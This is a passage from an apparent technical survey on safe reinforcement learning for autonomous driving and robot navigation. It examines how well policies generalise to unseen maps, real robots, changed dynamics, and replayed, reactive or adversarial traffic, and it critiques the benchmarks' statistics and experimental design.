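A neural network trained on a single layout can learn to link each sensor reading to a place on the route instead of to the obstacles around it. Training on a finite set of layouts makes this harder but still possible. With 100 roads, for example, the first lidar reading may be enough to identify which one the car is on.

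When the layout changes every episode, a robot cannot succeed by replaying a fixed sequence of commands, because those commands will eventually steer it into a hazard. However, its policy can still overfit to the distribution of layouts. For example, if a generator never produces a dead end, a robot can learn to drive into any opening it detects. This habit will work in every new room from that generator, so only tests in rooms from another source would reveal the problem.

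### More maps and different maps

In 2021, Li and colleagues measured how the number of training maps in MetaDrive affects performance on new ones. They trained PPO and SAC, without a safety constraint, on different numbers of maps with five training seeds, and tested each policy on held-out generated maps. Policies trained on a single map did much better on that map than on new ones. As the number of training maps grew, more test trips reached the destination and fewer ended in a crash or off the road. With enough maps, test performance matched training performance.

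These training and test roads all came from the same generator. Three further experiments used the recorded Waymo scenes.

In the first, SAC trained and drove only on recorded scenes. Larger training sets again improved the test results. With more than 100 training scenes, the policies did slightly better in the test than in training, probably because the test scenes were hand-picked.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues took the PPO policies trained on generated roads and tested them on the recorded Waymo scenes. The number of maps a policy had trained on made no difference to its performance on these scenes.

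The third experiment mixed the two sources in five training sets of 100 scenes each, with recorded scenes making up 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent. As the share of recorded training scenes rose, SAC reached its destination more often in the recorded test scenes. Its success rate in training fell, which suggests that the recorded scenes were harder to learn.

Li and colleagues conclude that more data from a different distribution cannot close the gap to real scenes. Their results fit this conclusion, but the traffic differed as well as the roads. Other cars on the generated roads reacted to the policy's car, for example by braking, while those in the recorded scenes repeated their logged paths. When a policy trained on generated roads was tested in recorded scenes, both the roads and the traffic were therefore unfamiliar, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

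The mixing experiment also kept the total at 100 scenes, so every recorded scene replaced a generated one. It shows that recorded scenes were more useful than generated ones for this test, but not whether adding 1,000 generated scenes to 100 recorded ones would help.

### The cost limit on unseen maps

Li and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps in their safety experiment, which set a cost limit of 1 per episode. The table gives the results on unseen maps. The last column again uses the reward as a rough measure of metres driven.

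| Method | Cost per episode | Success rate | Cost per 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a fixed penalty | 3.38 | 80.1% | 1.0 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 3.33 | 20.7% | 1.7 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.90 | 71.4% | 0.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.82 | 47.7% | 0.7 |
| CPO | 1.71 | 21.0% | 0.9 |

None of the three constrained methods met the limit of 1. If the margins Li and colleagues report are standard deviations over five training seeds, chance is unlikely to explain how far the two Lagrangian methods exceeded it. CPO's runs varied far more, averaging 1.71 with a margin of 1.02, so its true average could be near the limit. Its success rate varied just as widely, so some of its runs hardly learned to drive.

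However, SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains cost, had 44 per cent less cost than SAC with a fixed penalty, though its success rate was about nine percentage points lower. CPO had the lowest cost per episode only because its cars did not get as far. Per 100 metres, SAC-Lagrangian was the safest method in the table.

Li and colleagues say SAC-Lagrangian satisfied the constraint during training, but its test cost was nearly twice the limit. Training on a limited set of maps may explain this. In a separate experiment, they trained PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with a fixed penalty on map sets of different sizes and compared cost on the training maps with cost on new ones. With few training maps, both methods had a low cost in training and a high cost in the test. The gap shrank as the training set became more varied.

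A Lagrange multiplier cannot correct this failure because it responds only to the cost measured in training. Suppose a car learns where the broken-down lorries stand on five roads and stops hitting them. The measured cost drops below the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero, and nothing pushes the policy to be more careful on a sixth road. A designer could instead adjust the multiplier using the cost on a second set of maps, but those maps would then be part of training, and a fair test would need a third set.

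### Recorded streets and a second city

In experiments from December 2025, Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested five constrained methods with and without SRPL's forecasts of the next violation, using 1,000 held-out scenes each from Waymo and nuPlan. Each run lasted 3.84 million steps, with four training seeds per method.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the result without forecasts and the second is the result with them.

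| Method | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00, 1.52 | 88%, 82% | 3.26, 1.33 | 79%, 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03, 1.54 | 81%, 90% | 1.57, 1.15 | 72%, 66% |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 1.15, 1.22 | 67%, 92% | 2.49, 5.17 | 52%, 71% |
| CRPO | 2.61, 1.60 | 82%, 83% | 1.56, 3.52 | 92%, 74% |
| P3O | 1.96, 1.25 | 89%, 93% | 3.24, 2.75 | 78%, 85% |

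The methods without forecasts averaged about one unsafe step per Waymo scene, far more than the recorded human drivers. Each unsafe step added 2 to a method's cost, but Keswani and Bhattacharyya give no numerical cost limit, so readers cannot tell whether any method met one.

Forecasts lowered the cost for four of the five methods on Waymo and three on nuPlan. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. For CRPO, forecasts reduced the cost by more than a third on Waymo but more than doubled it on nuPlan. These results are too uneven to support a general claim that forecasts make driving policies safer.

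#### How large the effects are

They tested for significance by comparing the two versions of each method scene by scene. They report effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.86 for gains in success and 0.70 to 0.83 for reductions in cost, and they count 0.5 or more as large. They calculate effect size as $r = |z|/\sqrt{n}$, where $z$ is the standardised test statistic and $n$ is the sample size, which they give as 1,000 scenes.

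These values are hard to reconcile with the success rates. Let $b$ be the number of scenes in which only the version with forecasts succeeded, and $c$ the number in which only the other version did. For an outcome that is either success or failure, the test gives

$$r = \frac{|b - c|}{\sqrt{(b + c)\,n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{|b - c|}{n}}$$

The fraction under the last root is the change in the success rate. PPO-Lagrangian's success rate on Waymo rose from 81 to 90 per cent, so $r$ could be at most $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$, but the reported value is 0.85. That value is possible if $n$ counts only the scenes in which the two versions had different outcomes. The two versions would then have differed in about a tenth of the test scenes, and the version with forecasts would have succeeded in more than nine in ten of those. The improvement on the test set is still real, but the effect is "large" because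 most of the differing outcomes favoured the version with forecasts, even though few trips changed.

A statistically significant change can also be for the worse, as when the PID method's cost doubled on nuPlan. The test treats scenes as the only source of random variation, so it shows only that these particular trained policies differ. Judging whether the difference would persist after retraining requires comparing training seeds, and four per method is few.

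#### From one dataset to the other

Keswani and Bhattacharyya then tested each policy on the other dataset without further training. The table shows averages over all ten versions (five methods, each with and without forecasts).

| Test scenes | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | cost 1.69, success 85% | cost 3.44, success 72% |
| nuPlan | cost 2.60, success 75% | cost 3.25, success 68% |

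Cost doubled when policies trained on nuPlan drove in Waymo scenes, and rose by a quarter when policies trained on Waymo drove in nuPlan scenes. A few policies did better on one dataset after training on the other. CPO with forecasts had a cost of 0.86 on nuPlan after training on Waymo, compared with 1.33 after training on nuPlan.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the asymmetry to variety. The Waymo scenes have more vehicles, longer routes and more intersections, so a policy trained on them may already have encountered situations like those in nuPlan. This explanation agrees with the MetaDrive results, but the two datasets differ in many ways, and nuPlan has almost twice as many pedestrians. Training on more and less varied subsets of a single dataset would test the explanation more directly.

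Adding forecasts reduced cost in six of the ten transfers. It reduced PPO-Lagrangian's cost in both directions, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend combining the two where safety matters most. However, PPO-Lagrangian's success rate also fell in both transfers, from 75 to 60 per cent on Waymo and from 65 to 49 per cent on nuPlan. Part of the lower cost may come from shorter trips, because a car that stops or leaves its route early has less opportunity to hit anything.

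#### Noisy sensors

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also added random errors to the lidar readings on the same Waymo streets and ran each policy on 500 scenes per noise level. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise, but with forecasts it stayed below 3 at every level tested.

To find the reason, they compared each policy's steering and acceleration commands on 100 observations, with and without noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 5 metres, or one-tenth of the sensor's range, forecasts reduced the variance of the commands by about 80 percentage points. With noise a tenth as large, the reduction was only 3.5 points.

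It is unclear why the forecasts would help, because the forecasting network receives the same noisy readings as the policy. The network may group many similar readings into a few risk levels, so that small errors seldom move a reading from one level to another. The noise was also artificial: Gaussian errors average out across 120 readings, whereas fog or a dirty sensor can distort many neighbouring readings in the same direction. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that policies still need testing under more realistic faults.

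### Obstacle courses and a physical robot

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, ran a comparable experiment with the BARN obstacle courses and also tested some of the policies outside the simulator. Their robot, a wheeled Jackal, follows a path about 10 metres long through a field of obstacles. Its policy receives lidar readings and the goal's position and outputs a speed and a turning rate. They trained the policy with TD3, an algorithm that, like SAC, reuses stored steps.

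Xu and colleagues trained policies on 5, 10, 50, 100 and 250 static courses and tested every policy on the same 50 held-out courses. The success rate on the held-out courses rose from 43 per cent with 5 training courses to 74 per cent with 250. On training courses it was about 80 per cent, so a gap of roughly five percentage points remained even with the largest set. The researchers had checked that every course was solvable, so the failures on training courses came from the learning method.

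#### A constraint as a substitute for variety

Xu and colleagues also trained a Lagrangian version of TD3, which handles collisions as a constraint separate from the reward, on 50 courses. This version and ordinary TD3 both succeeded on about 80 per cent of the training courses. On the held-out courses, the Lagrangian version succeeded in 74 per cent of runs and ordinary TD3 in 65 per cent. Adding the constraint helped as much as increasing the number of training courses from 50 to 250.

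Xu and colleagues suggest that the constraint acts as regularisation, discouraging solutions that fit the training courses too closely. A robot that has to keep clear of obstacles cannot rely on having memorised how to squeeze past a particular corner. The explanation is plausible, but the nine-percentage-point difference amounts to four or five of the 50 courses, and each average rests on three training runs. Li and colleagues' policies overfitted when trained on few maps despite their constraint, so a constraint is at best a partial substitute for more training layouts.

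The table also includes two kinds of controller for comparison. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a learned model of the robot's motion to plan a few steps ahead. The Dynamic Window Approach (DWA) is a classical planner that needs no training. It repeatedly picks a speed and turning rate from those the robot can reach within a short time.

| Controller | Success on held-out courses | Time to finish a successful run | Time until a failed run ended |
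|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 65% | 7.5 s | 8.0 s |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 74% | 8.6 s | 16.2 s |
| MPC | 70% | 24.7 s | 55.7 s |
| DWA | 82% | 35.6 s | 62.7 s |

Xu and colleagues interpret a longer time until failure as a sign of safety, because a robot that cannot finish should at least avoid collisions. But the measure counts runs that exceeded the 80-second limit as well as collisions, so timeouts raise the average. If one in nine failed runs under the Lagrangian method timed out and the rest crashed after 8 seconds, the average would be 16 seconds. Separate rates for collisions and timeouts would show how much safer the robot was.

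The classical planner had the highest success rate but took about four times as long as the Lagrangian policy. Comparisons limited to learned policies would leave out this result, which matters to anyone choosing a controller for a warehouse robot that does not need to work quickly.

#### Nine runs on real floors

Xu and colleagues then ran six controllers on a physical Jackal in three places: a course like those in the benchmark, a cramped indoor space and a large area with a 30-metre path. Each controller had three attempts in each place.

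| Controller | Training courses | Successful runs out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 50 | 2 |
| TD3 | 250 | 9 |
| TD3 with memory of four steps | 50 | 7 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 50 | 6 |
| MPC | 50 | 6 |
| DWA | none | 8 |

The most convincing difference is between the two ordinary TD3 policies. Their success rates in simulation differed by only nine percentage points, but one failed in seven of nine real runs and the other failed in none. If all nine runs had been independent, two equally good policies would rarely produce such a result.

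The evidence that the constraint helped is weaker. If the Lagrangian and the ordinary policy trained on 50 courses were equally good, the Lagrangian one would still lead by at least 6 to 2 by chance in about 8 per cent of such experiments. Its results also varied by place, from success in every attempt on the familiar kind of course to one success in three attempts on the long path.

Giving the policy recent observations as well as the current one helped more on the real robot than in simulation, where the gain was only three percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest that a real robot needs this history to work out its own state because the real world is less predictable than a simulator. A benchmark in which the robot always moves as expected would hide this advantage.

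Xu and colleagues did not deploy a Lagrangian policy trained on 250 courses, so it is unknown whether a constraint still helps once the training set is varied enough. This is probably the most useful question for a designer.

### Changed dynamics

A robot can also fail in a room whose layout it trained on if it moves differently than it did in simulation. The floor may be more slippery than the simulated one or the motors slower to respond, and a policy that braked just in time in training will then stop too late.

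Researchers often call this problem safe transfer, but they use "transfer" for different kinds of experiments. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without a constraint on the hardest level of a task for half of the steps, then trained the resulting network with a constrained method on the same level for the other half. They also tested it on that level, so the experiment measured whether a skilled but unsafe policy can learn to be safe, not whether a safe policy stays safe somewhere new.

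Starting from the unconstrained policy helped only on the task where a two-legged robot steps between hazard zones. Constrained methods trained from scratch were too cautious there and left much of their cost allowance unused. Starting from the unconstrained policy gave no advantage on Goal, and on the arm task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit after the switch.

Tomilin and colleagues also tried a curriculum, in which each method trained on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn for the same total number of steps. This helped on the stepping and low-ceiling tasks, and it helped most methods on the arm task, but it again did not help on Goal. For a designer with a simulator, practising on easier versions seems more promising than adding safety afterwards, although the benefit depends on the task.

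#### Training with interference

Research on transfer in the stricter sense began earlier. In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) framed the problem as learning a safe policy where mistakes do little harm, then using it in a more complex environment where they do more harm, while still meeting the constraints. They studied it with a robot that walks around obstacles using camera images.

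Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that earlier methods guarantee safe transfer only if the new environment preserves the dynamics relevant to safety. In practice some difference is almost inevitable, so they aim to keep the agent safe even when the dynamics change.

*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, 2024) uses two agents, a guide and a student. The guide trains in a controlled environment where violations do no harm. It has no task there and learns only to act safely while disturbances interfere with its actions. It then teaches the student in the new environment, where the student has to learn the task.

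Interfering with a robot's actions is a convenient way to simulate unknown physics. If the robot commands full braking and a disturbance weakens the command, the result resembles full braking on a wet floor. A guide that has learned to handle such disturbances will brake earlier and keep more distance. Zubia and colleagues report that the resulting policies were robust to changed dynamics and remained safe after transfer.

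Disturbing a robot's commands during training can only move it in ways that some other command could have. A small robot whose wheels allow only driving and turning has no command for moving sideways, so this training may not prepare it for a gust of wind that pushes it sideways.

#### Averages over many simulators

The most common way to prepare a robot for unknown physics is domain randomisation. The designer runs many copies of the simulator, each with its own friction, mass or motor strength, and trains one policy in all of them. A constrained version requires the average cost over the copies to stay within the limit:

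$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\bigl[C_{\xi}(\pi)\bigr] \le d$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the physical settings of one copy, $\mu$ is the distribution they come from, and $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under those settings.

This condition has the same weakness as an average over episodes. Suppose the policy has a cost of 5 in the half of the copies with a dry floor and 45 in the half with a wet floor. Its average cost is 25, which meets the usual limit, but on a real wet floor it would exceed that limit by 20. The real floor may also be unlike any of the copies.

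To quantify the second problem, As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive an upper bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[C_{\xi}(\pi)\bigr] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\xi}(s,a)\bigr]$$

$D_\xi(s,a)$ measures how far the simulated outcome of action $a$ in state $s$ is from the real outcome, and $L_C$ measures how sharply future cost can change when the state changes slightly. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the fraction equals 99 times $L_C$. A simulator that looks accurate at each step can therefore still give a badly misleading estimate of cost over an episode.

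Nobody can calculate the last term without data from the real robot, so SPiDR replaces it with a quantity that a simulator can supply. At each step, the program sends the same action to $n$ copies with different settings and checks how much their predictions of the next state disagree. It adds this disagreement to the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}\bigl(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\bigr)$$

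where $s_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the state that copy $i$ predicts. The factor $\lambda$ is a fixed setting here and not a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose three copies predict that a slow robot will roll on by 9, 10 and 11 centimetres, and that a fast one will roll on by 5, 10 and 15. The variance, and with it the added cost, is 25 times as large for the fast robot. A constrained method trained on $\tilde c$ learns to avoid situations in which the outcome depends heavily on physics that the designer does not know.

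According to As and colleagues, the policies met their safety constraints on two physical robots without any practice in the real world, while those trained with plain domain randomisation often did not. The policies also performed at least as well as those trained with plain domain randomisation. As and colleagues also tested the method between different simulators, including on Safety Gym tasks. Because the method changes only the cost, it works with any of the usual constrained algorithms.

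The method provably keeps the real robot within the limit if $\lambda$ is large enough and the mismatch between simulation and reality is bounded, but a designer cannot verify either condition from simulated data alone. Disagreement between copies also does not reveal errors that all of them share. If every copy leaves out a cable dragging behind the robot, their predictions agree, so the penalty is zero and does not make the policy more careful. Where the copies do disagree, the penalty can be too large and keep the robot away from safe places.

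### What a held-out test keeps the same

Each of these tests changed some part of the situation and kept the rest.

| Test | New to the policy | Same as in training |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, held-out seeds | Arrangement of roads and traffic | Road blocks, driver model, physics |
| MetaDrive, generated roads to Waymo scenes | Road shapes, traffic that replays its log | Simulated car, sensors and physics |
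| Waymo to nuPlan and back | Streets, density of traffic | Simulated car, sensors and physics |
| Held-out BARN courses | Positions of obstacles | Robot, physics, type of course |
| Physical Jackal | Real sensors, motors and surroundings | Type of robot, obstacles that do not move |
| SPiDR on physical robots | Real dynamics | Task and definition of cost |

A good result supports claims only about what the middle column lists. For instance, the tests on recorded scenes cannot show whether a policy depends on the simulated car's brakes, because every scene uses the same ones. The Jackal runs varied the physics, but they provide no evidence about how a policy handles people walking across the robot's path.

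The Waymo test set is also too small for even a perfect score to show whether the policy drives as safely as a person. Its 1,000 scenes average about 130 metres each, or about 130 kilometres in total, and human drivers go much further than that between crashes.

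## Replayed, reacting and adversarial traffic

When a tested car drives differently from the person in a recorded scene, the test designer has to choose how the other road users behave. They can repeat their recorded paths, react to the tested car, or try to make it crash. The same driving policy can look safe under one choice and dangerous under another.

Suppose a recorded driver merged onto a main road at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed, and did not brake for several seconds. The tested car takes this driver's place but brakes earlier and slows to 10 metres per second. Under log replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed, closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits the tested car after four seconds. Under rule-based reactive traffic, the car behind slows down too, and avoids the collision.

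On a real road, the driver behind would almost certainly have braked, so the replay test counts a crash that the tested car would not have caused. The effect on training is worse, because a constrained method adds the crash to the cost, the Lagrange multiplier rises, and the policy learns not to brake earlier than the recorded driver did.

Some benchmarks count every overlap between two vehicles as a collision. Others count only collisions for which the tested car is at fault, as *MDG* (2025) describes for nuPlan's closed-loop score. ("Closed-loop" means that the tested car's actions change what happens next.) A fault rule easily excludes the rear-end crash in the merge, but it is harder to apply at a junction, where a replayed car may drive through a spot that the recorded driver had already left.

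Reactive traffic can produce the opposite error. If the tested car cuts in much too close but the car behind always stops in time, the test records no crash, and the policy isn't trained to leave more room.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Most reactive traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed and the vehicle in front:

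$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^4 - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $\dot v$ its acceleration, $v_0$ its desired speed, $a$ its maximum acceleration, and $s$ the gap to the vehicle in front. The exponent is usually 4. The desired gap $s^*$ consists of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the vehicle covers in time $T$, and a term that grows with the closing speed $\Delta v$ and depends on a comfortable braking rate $b$.

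In the merge, let $v_0 = 20$, $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $s_0 = 2$ and $T = 1$, in metres and seconds. While both cars drive at 15 metres per second, the desired gap is 17 metres, the actual gap is 20, and the formula gives an acceleration of almost zero. When the tested car slows to 10 metres per second, the closing speed is 5 and the desired gap rises to 43.5 metres. The follower then brakes at about 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary.

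The IDM formula has no upper limit on braking. If the tested car cuts in 3 metres ahead while driving 10 metres per second slower, the follower has to brake at about 17 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, roughly twice what a real car can manage on a dry road. Unless the simulator caps the braking, the IDM follower brakes that hard and avoids the collision.

Simulators also differ in how they steer these vehicles. In nuPlan, an IDM vehicle follows the centre of its lane. In *Waymax*, a fast simulator built on Waymo recordings (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), it follows its recorded path and changes only its speed, so neither simulator's IDM vehicles swerve. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's developers left pedestrians and cyclists on their recorded paths because they are often uncooperative and their behaviour is hard to model. As a result, a pedestrian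 can walk into a stopped car even in nuPlan's "reactive" traffic.

IDM vehicles also do not cooperate in every situation. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *nuPlan-R* that they respond only to the vehicle ahead, so at a junction one may drive across the tested car's path without reacting to it. With the same program driving the tested car, 2.33 per cent of simulated vehicles collided with it under IDM, compared with 1.53 per cent under replay. IDM can therefore hide a dangerous cut-in and also cause an unfair crash at a junction.

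### Traffic models learned from data

A learned traffic model replaces the formula with a neural network, usually one trained to imitate recorded drivers. *TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a reinforcement learning benchmark that uses such traffic. Its simulator calls a commercial online service to fill the map with vehicles in plausible positions, then calls it at every time step to get each vehicle's movement. The five validation scenarios are separate from the training scenarios and include a parked vehicle blocking the road, a roundabout and an oncoming car in the tested car's lane.

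Lavington and colleagues trained four standard algorithms, none with a cost limit. Agents trained among other vehicles coped reasonably well on both empty and busy roads, while agents trained on empty roads did badly in traffic. Even the best agents crashed and left the road at a noticeable rate. The online service means users don't have to run a large model themselves, but the test is repeatable only as long as the provider keeps the same model available.

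Newer simulators use several kinds of learned traffic. SMART, a model that won a 2024 Waymo competition for simulated traffic, divides driving into half-second pieces of movement and repeatedly predicts the next piece for every vehicle, much as a language model predicts the next word. Peng and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts from random paths and removes the noise step by step. They save computation by making only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car react, while the rest replay their recordings.

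Simulated traffic can also learn to drive without imitation. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues trained traffic by self-play, in which one PPO policy drives every vehicle in the scene. One version of the policy takes ten additional numbers as input, which set the weight it gives to different aspects of driving. A tester can change these numbers to make the same network drive aggressively or cautiously.

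*Driving is a Game* (2025) argues that models trained on human driving can behave more like people than IDM does. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested how traffic models react to a car that departs from its recorded path. All the learned models caused far fewer collisions than log replay, but the models that best matched recorded driving did not always react best. MTR matched it less closely than CTG and still had fewer collisions with the test car. A network trained to fit recordings has few examples of how people respond to a car that does something unexpected.

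### One policy, several kinds of traffic

The cleanest evidence on how the type of traffic affects scores comes from testing the same trained policy in each type. Fu and colleagues ran this test in Waymax with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in a fixed list. They trained with three seeds and a reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road.

| Traffic in training | Crash rate in replayed traffic | Crash rate in IDM traffic |
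|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| IDM | 25.2% | 6.5% |

Changing only the test traffic from IDM to replay raised the crash rate of the replay-trained policies by about three-quarters. Some of the additional crashes were probably caused by replayed vehicles that could not brake, and others by policy errors that IDM traffic had prevented from becoming crashes. The crash rates alone are not enough to determine how many crashes had each cause.

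The crash rate of policies trained in IDM traffic almost quadrupled in replayed traffic. Unfair collisions are unlikely to explain all of this increase, because replay-trained policies crashed only a third as often in the same scenes. Fu and colleagues suggest that policies have little incentive to learn to avoid IDM vehicles, because those vehicles stop for them. Replay-trained policies were also safer in IDM traffic, which suggests that harsh traffic can be useful for training even when it is unfair. However, the experiment used one algorithm with a simple reward, and a policy with a tight cost limit might respond to unfair crashes by hardly driving.

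Examining failures individually can show who was at fault. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) examined 56 failures of self-play policies in Waymax's IDM traffic. The tested car was clearly at fault in the 18 per cent of failures where it drove too close to the road edge and hit it, and in the 13 per cent where it left too little room when passing another vehicle.

#### Changes in the nuPlan rankings

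nuPlan gives each planner, the program that chooses the car's path, one score in replayed traffic and one in IDM traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) notes that the two scores are computed identically and differ only in the traffic. Diffusion Planner, which imitates recorded drivers, dropped from 89.9 in replay to 82.8 with IDM in *MDG*'s comparison. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates 15 candidate plans and picks the best, scored about 92 in each. The reinforcement-learning planner in *CaRL* (2025) also changed little, from 91.3 to 90.6. An imitator has mostly seen traffic that matches the recorded driver's behaviour, so it has more trouble when the traffic departs from the recording.

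Peng and colleagues then replaced IDM with their diffusion traffic. These are the scores out of 100 on nuPlan's harder test scenes:

| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with a learned forecast) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

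The two best planners under IDM ranked below both imitators under learned traffic. On the randomly chosen scenes, the changes were smaller and PDM-Closed stayed first. Peng and colleagues conclude that the rule-based planners had benefited from IDM's simple behaviour. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) also found that testing with IDM traffic overestimates planners' performance and that rankings change with learned traffic.

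The human drive in the bottom row is a fixed recording and cannot respond when IDM vehicles leave their recorded paths, so its low score does not mean that the person drove badly. Its much higher score under learned traffic suggests that this traffic stays closer to the recording. Staying closer to the recording also helps planners that imitate recorded drivers, whether or not they interact better with other vehicles.

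The scoring can add to this advantage. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC* found that some of nuPlan's rules compare the car's path with the recorded one and lower the score of a planner that drives well along a different path. This happens even in ordinary IDM traffic, and replacing the traffic model does not fix it.

#### Eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners against eight kinds of traffic. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane-keeping. The table shows some of their results for 1,000 Waymo scenes selected for heavy interaction.

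| Planner | Replay | IDM | SMART | Self-play PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 12.1 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 20.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 20.6 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 29.1 |
| PPO | 38.8 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 59.5 |
| SMART | 37.7 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 33.3 |

Three of these planners had their lowest score in the table under replay, while SMART, which learned by imitating Waymo recordings, had its highest. PPO led SMART by 19 points under IDM but by only one point under replay.

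Distelzweig and colleagues found that PPO did best among copies of itself, and concluded that self-play policies overfit to the traffic they trained with. The table supports this only weakly. PPO's score fell by 22 per cent from self-play to IDM traffic, but the scores of the two rule-based planners, which had not trained with any traffic, fell by 17 and 27 per cent. Self-play traffic may simply be easier to drive in.

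### Searching for dangerous scenarios

Ordinary replayed or reactive traffic rarely produces a near-crash. A tester can create one by changing another vehicle's path until it threatens the tested car. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fast way to do this with Waymo scenes in MetaDrive and used it for both training and testing.

Each scene lasts nine seconds. The generator keeps the first second and changes the path of one opponent vehicle over the remaining eight. A motion-prediction network, trained on real traffic, proposes 32 paths for the opponent and gives each a probability. The generator also keeps the tested car's five most recent runs through the same scene. It then chooses the opponent path $i$ that maximises

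$$P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} Q_j\,\alpha^{k_{ij}}$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of the opponent's path, $Q_j$ is the probability of the tested car's run $j$ under its policy, and $k_{ij}$ is the first time step at which the two vehicles would touch. A pair that never touches contributes zero. The factor $\alpha = 0.99$ gives less weight to later collisions, which are harder to predict.

Suppose the five runs have equal weights of 0.2. Staying in lane has a probability of 0.6, but the opponent hits nothing, so the value is zero. Cutting in has a probability of 0.1 and hits four of the five runs at step 30, for a value of $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.74 = 0.059$. Swerving across two lanes hits all five runs at step 10, but its probability is only 0.01, so its value is 0.009. The generator therefore chooses the cut-in, because weighting collisions by the path's probability favors attacks that are plausible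 as well as dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with TD3 on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others. One group trained only with replayed traffic, a second with attacks from hand-written rules, and a third with attacks prepared in advance against the recorded driver. A fourth group trained with CAT, which generated new attacks throughout training based on how the policy was driving at the time.

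| Training traffic | Crash rate, replay | Crash rate, attacks | Route completed, replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks prepared in advance | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

CAT reduced crashes by about a third in both the replay and attack tests without shortening the trips. Cars trained on rule-based attacks had almost the same crash rate under attack but completed less of their routes. The attack test favours CAT because it uses the same attack generator as CAT's training. The replay test does not have this problem, but its crash rates include collisions with vehicles that could not react. In a separate check, the tested car, driven by IDM, crashed in 34 per cent of the unmodified replayed scenes.

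#### SafeBench

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) is a reusable set of dangerous scenarios in CARLA. It is based on eight situations that often precede real crashes, such as an oncoming car during a left turn or another driver running a red light, with ten routes for each.

Four generators then searched for dangerous versions of the scenarios. One varies the starting positions of other road users, and another bends the paths of nearby vehicles. The other two use rules or explicit constraints to keep the scenarios realistic. Xu and colleagues ran four driving algorithms on all 3,140 resulting scenarios and kept the 2,352 in which at least two algorithms crashed.

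SAC, TD3 and PPO were trained in ordinary scenarios. On an overall score from 0 to 1, SAC fell from 0.83 in ordinary scenarios to 0.50 in dangerous ones, TD3 from 0.83 to 0.52, and PPO from 0.82 to 0.62. SAC crashed in 83 per cent of the dangerous scenarios, TD3 in 78 per cent and PPO in 60 per cent.

The scenario selection produced part of this result. If Xu and colleagues used the same four trained policies for the selection and the final test, the average crash rate had to be at least 50 per cent, because they had removed every scenario in which fewer than two policies crashed. Researchers can still use the set to compare how often new policies crash, but the original four policies' crash rates do not estimate how often they would fail in dangerous situations generally.

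### Unrealistic and unavoidable attacks

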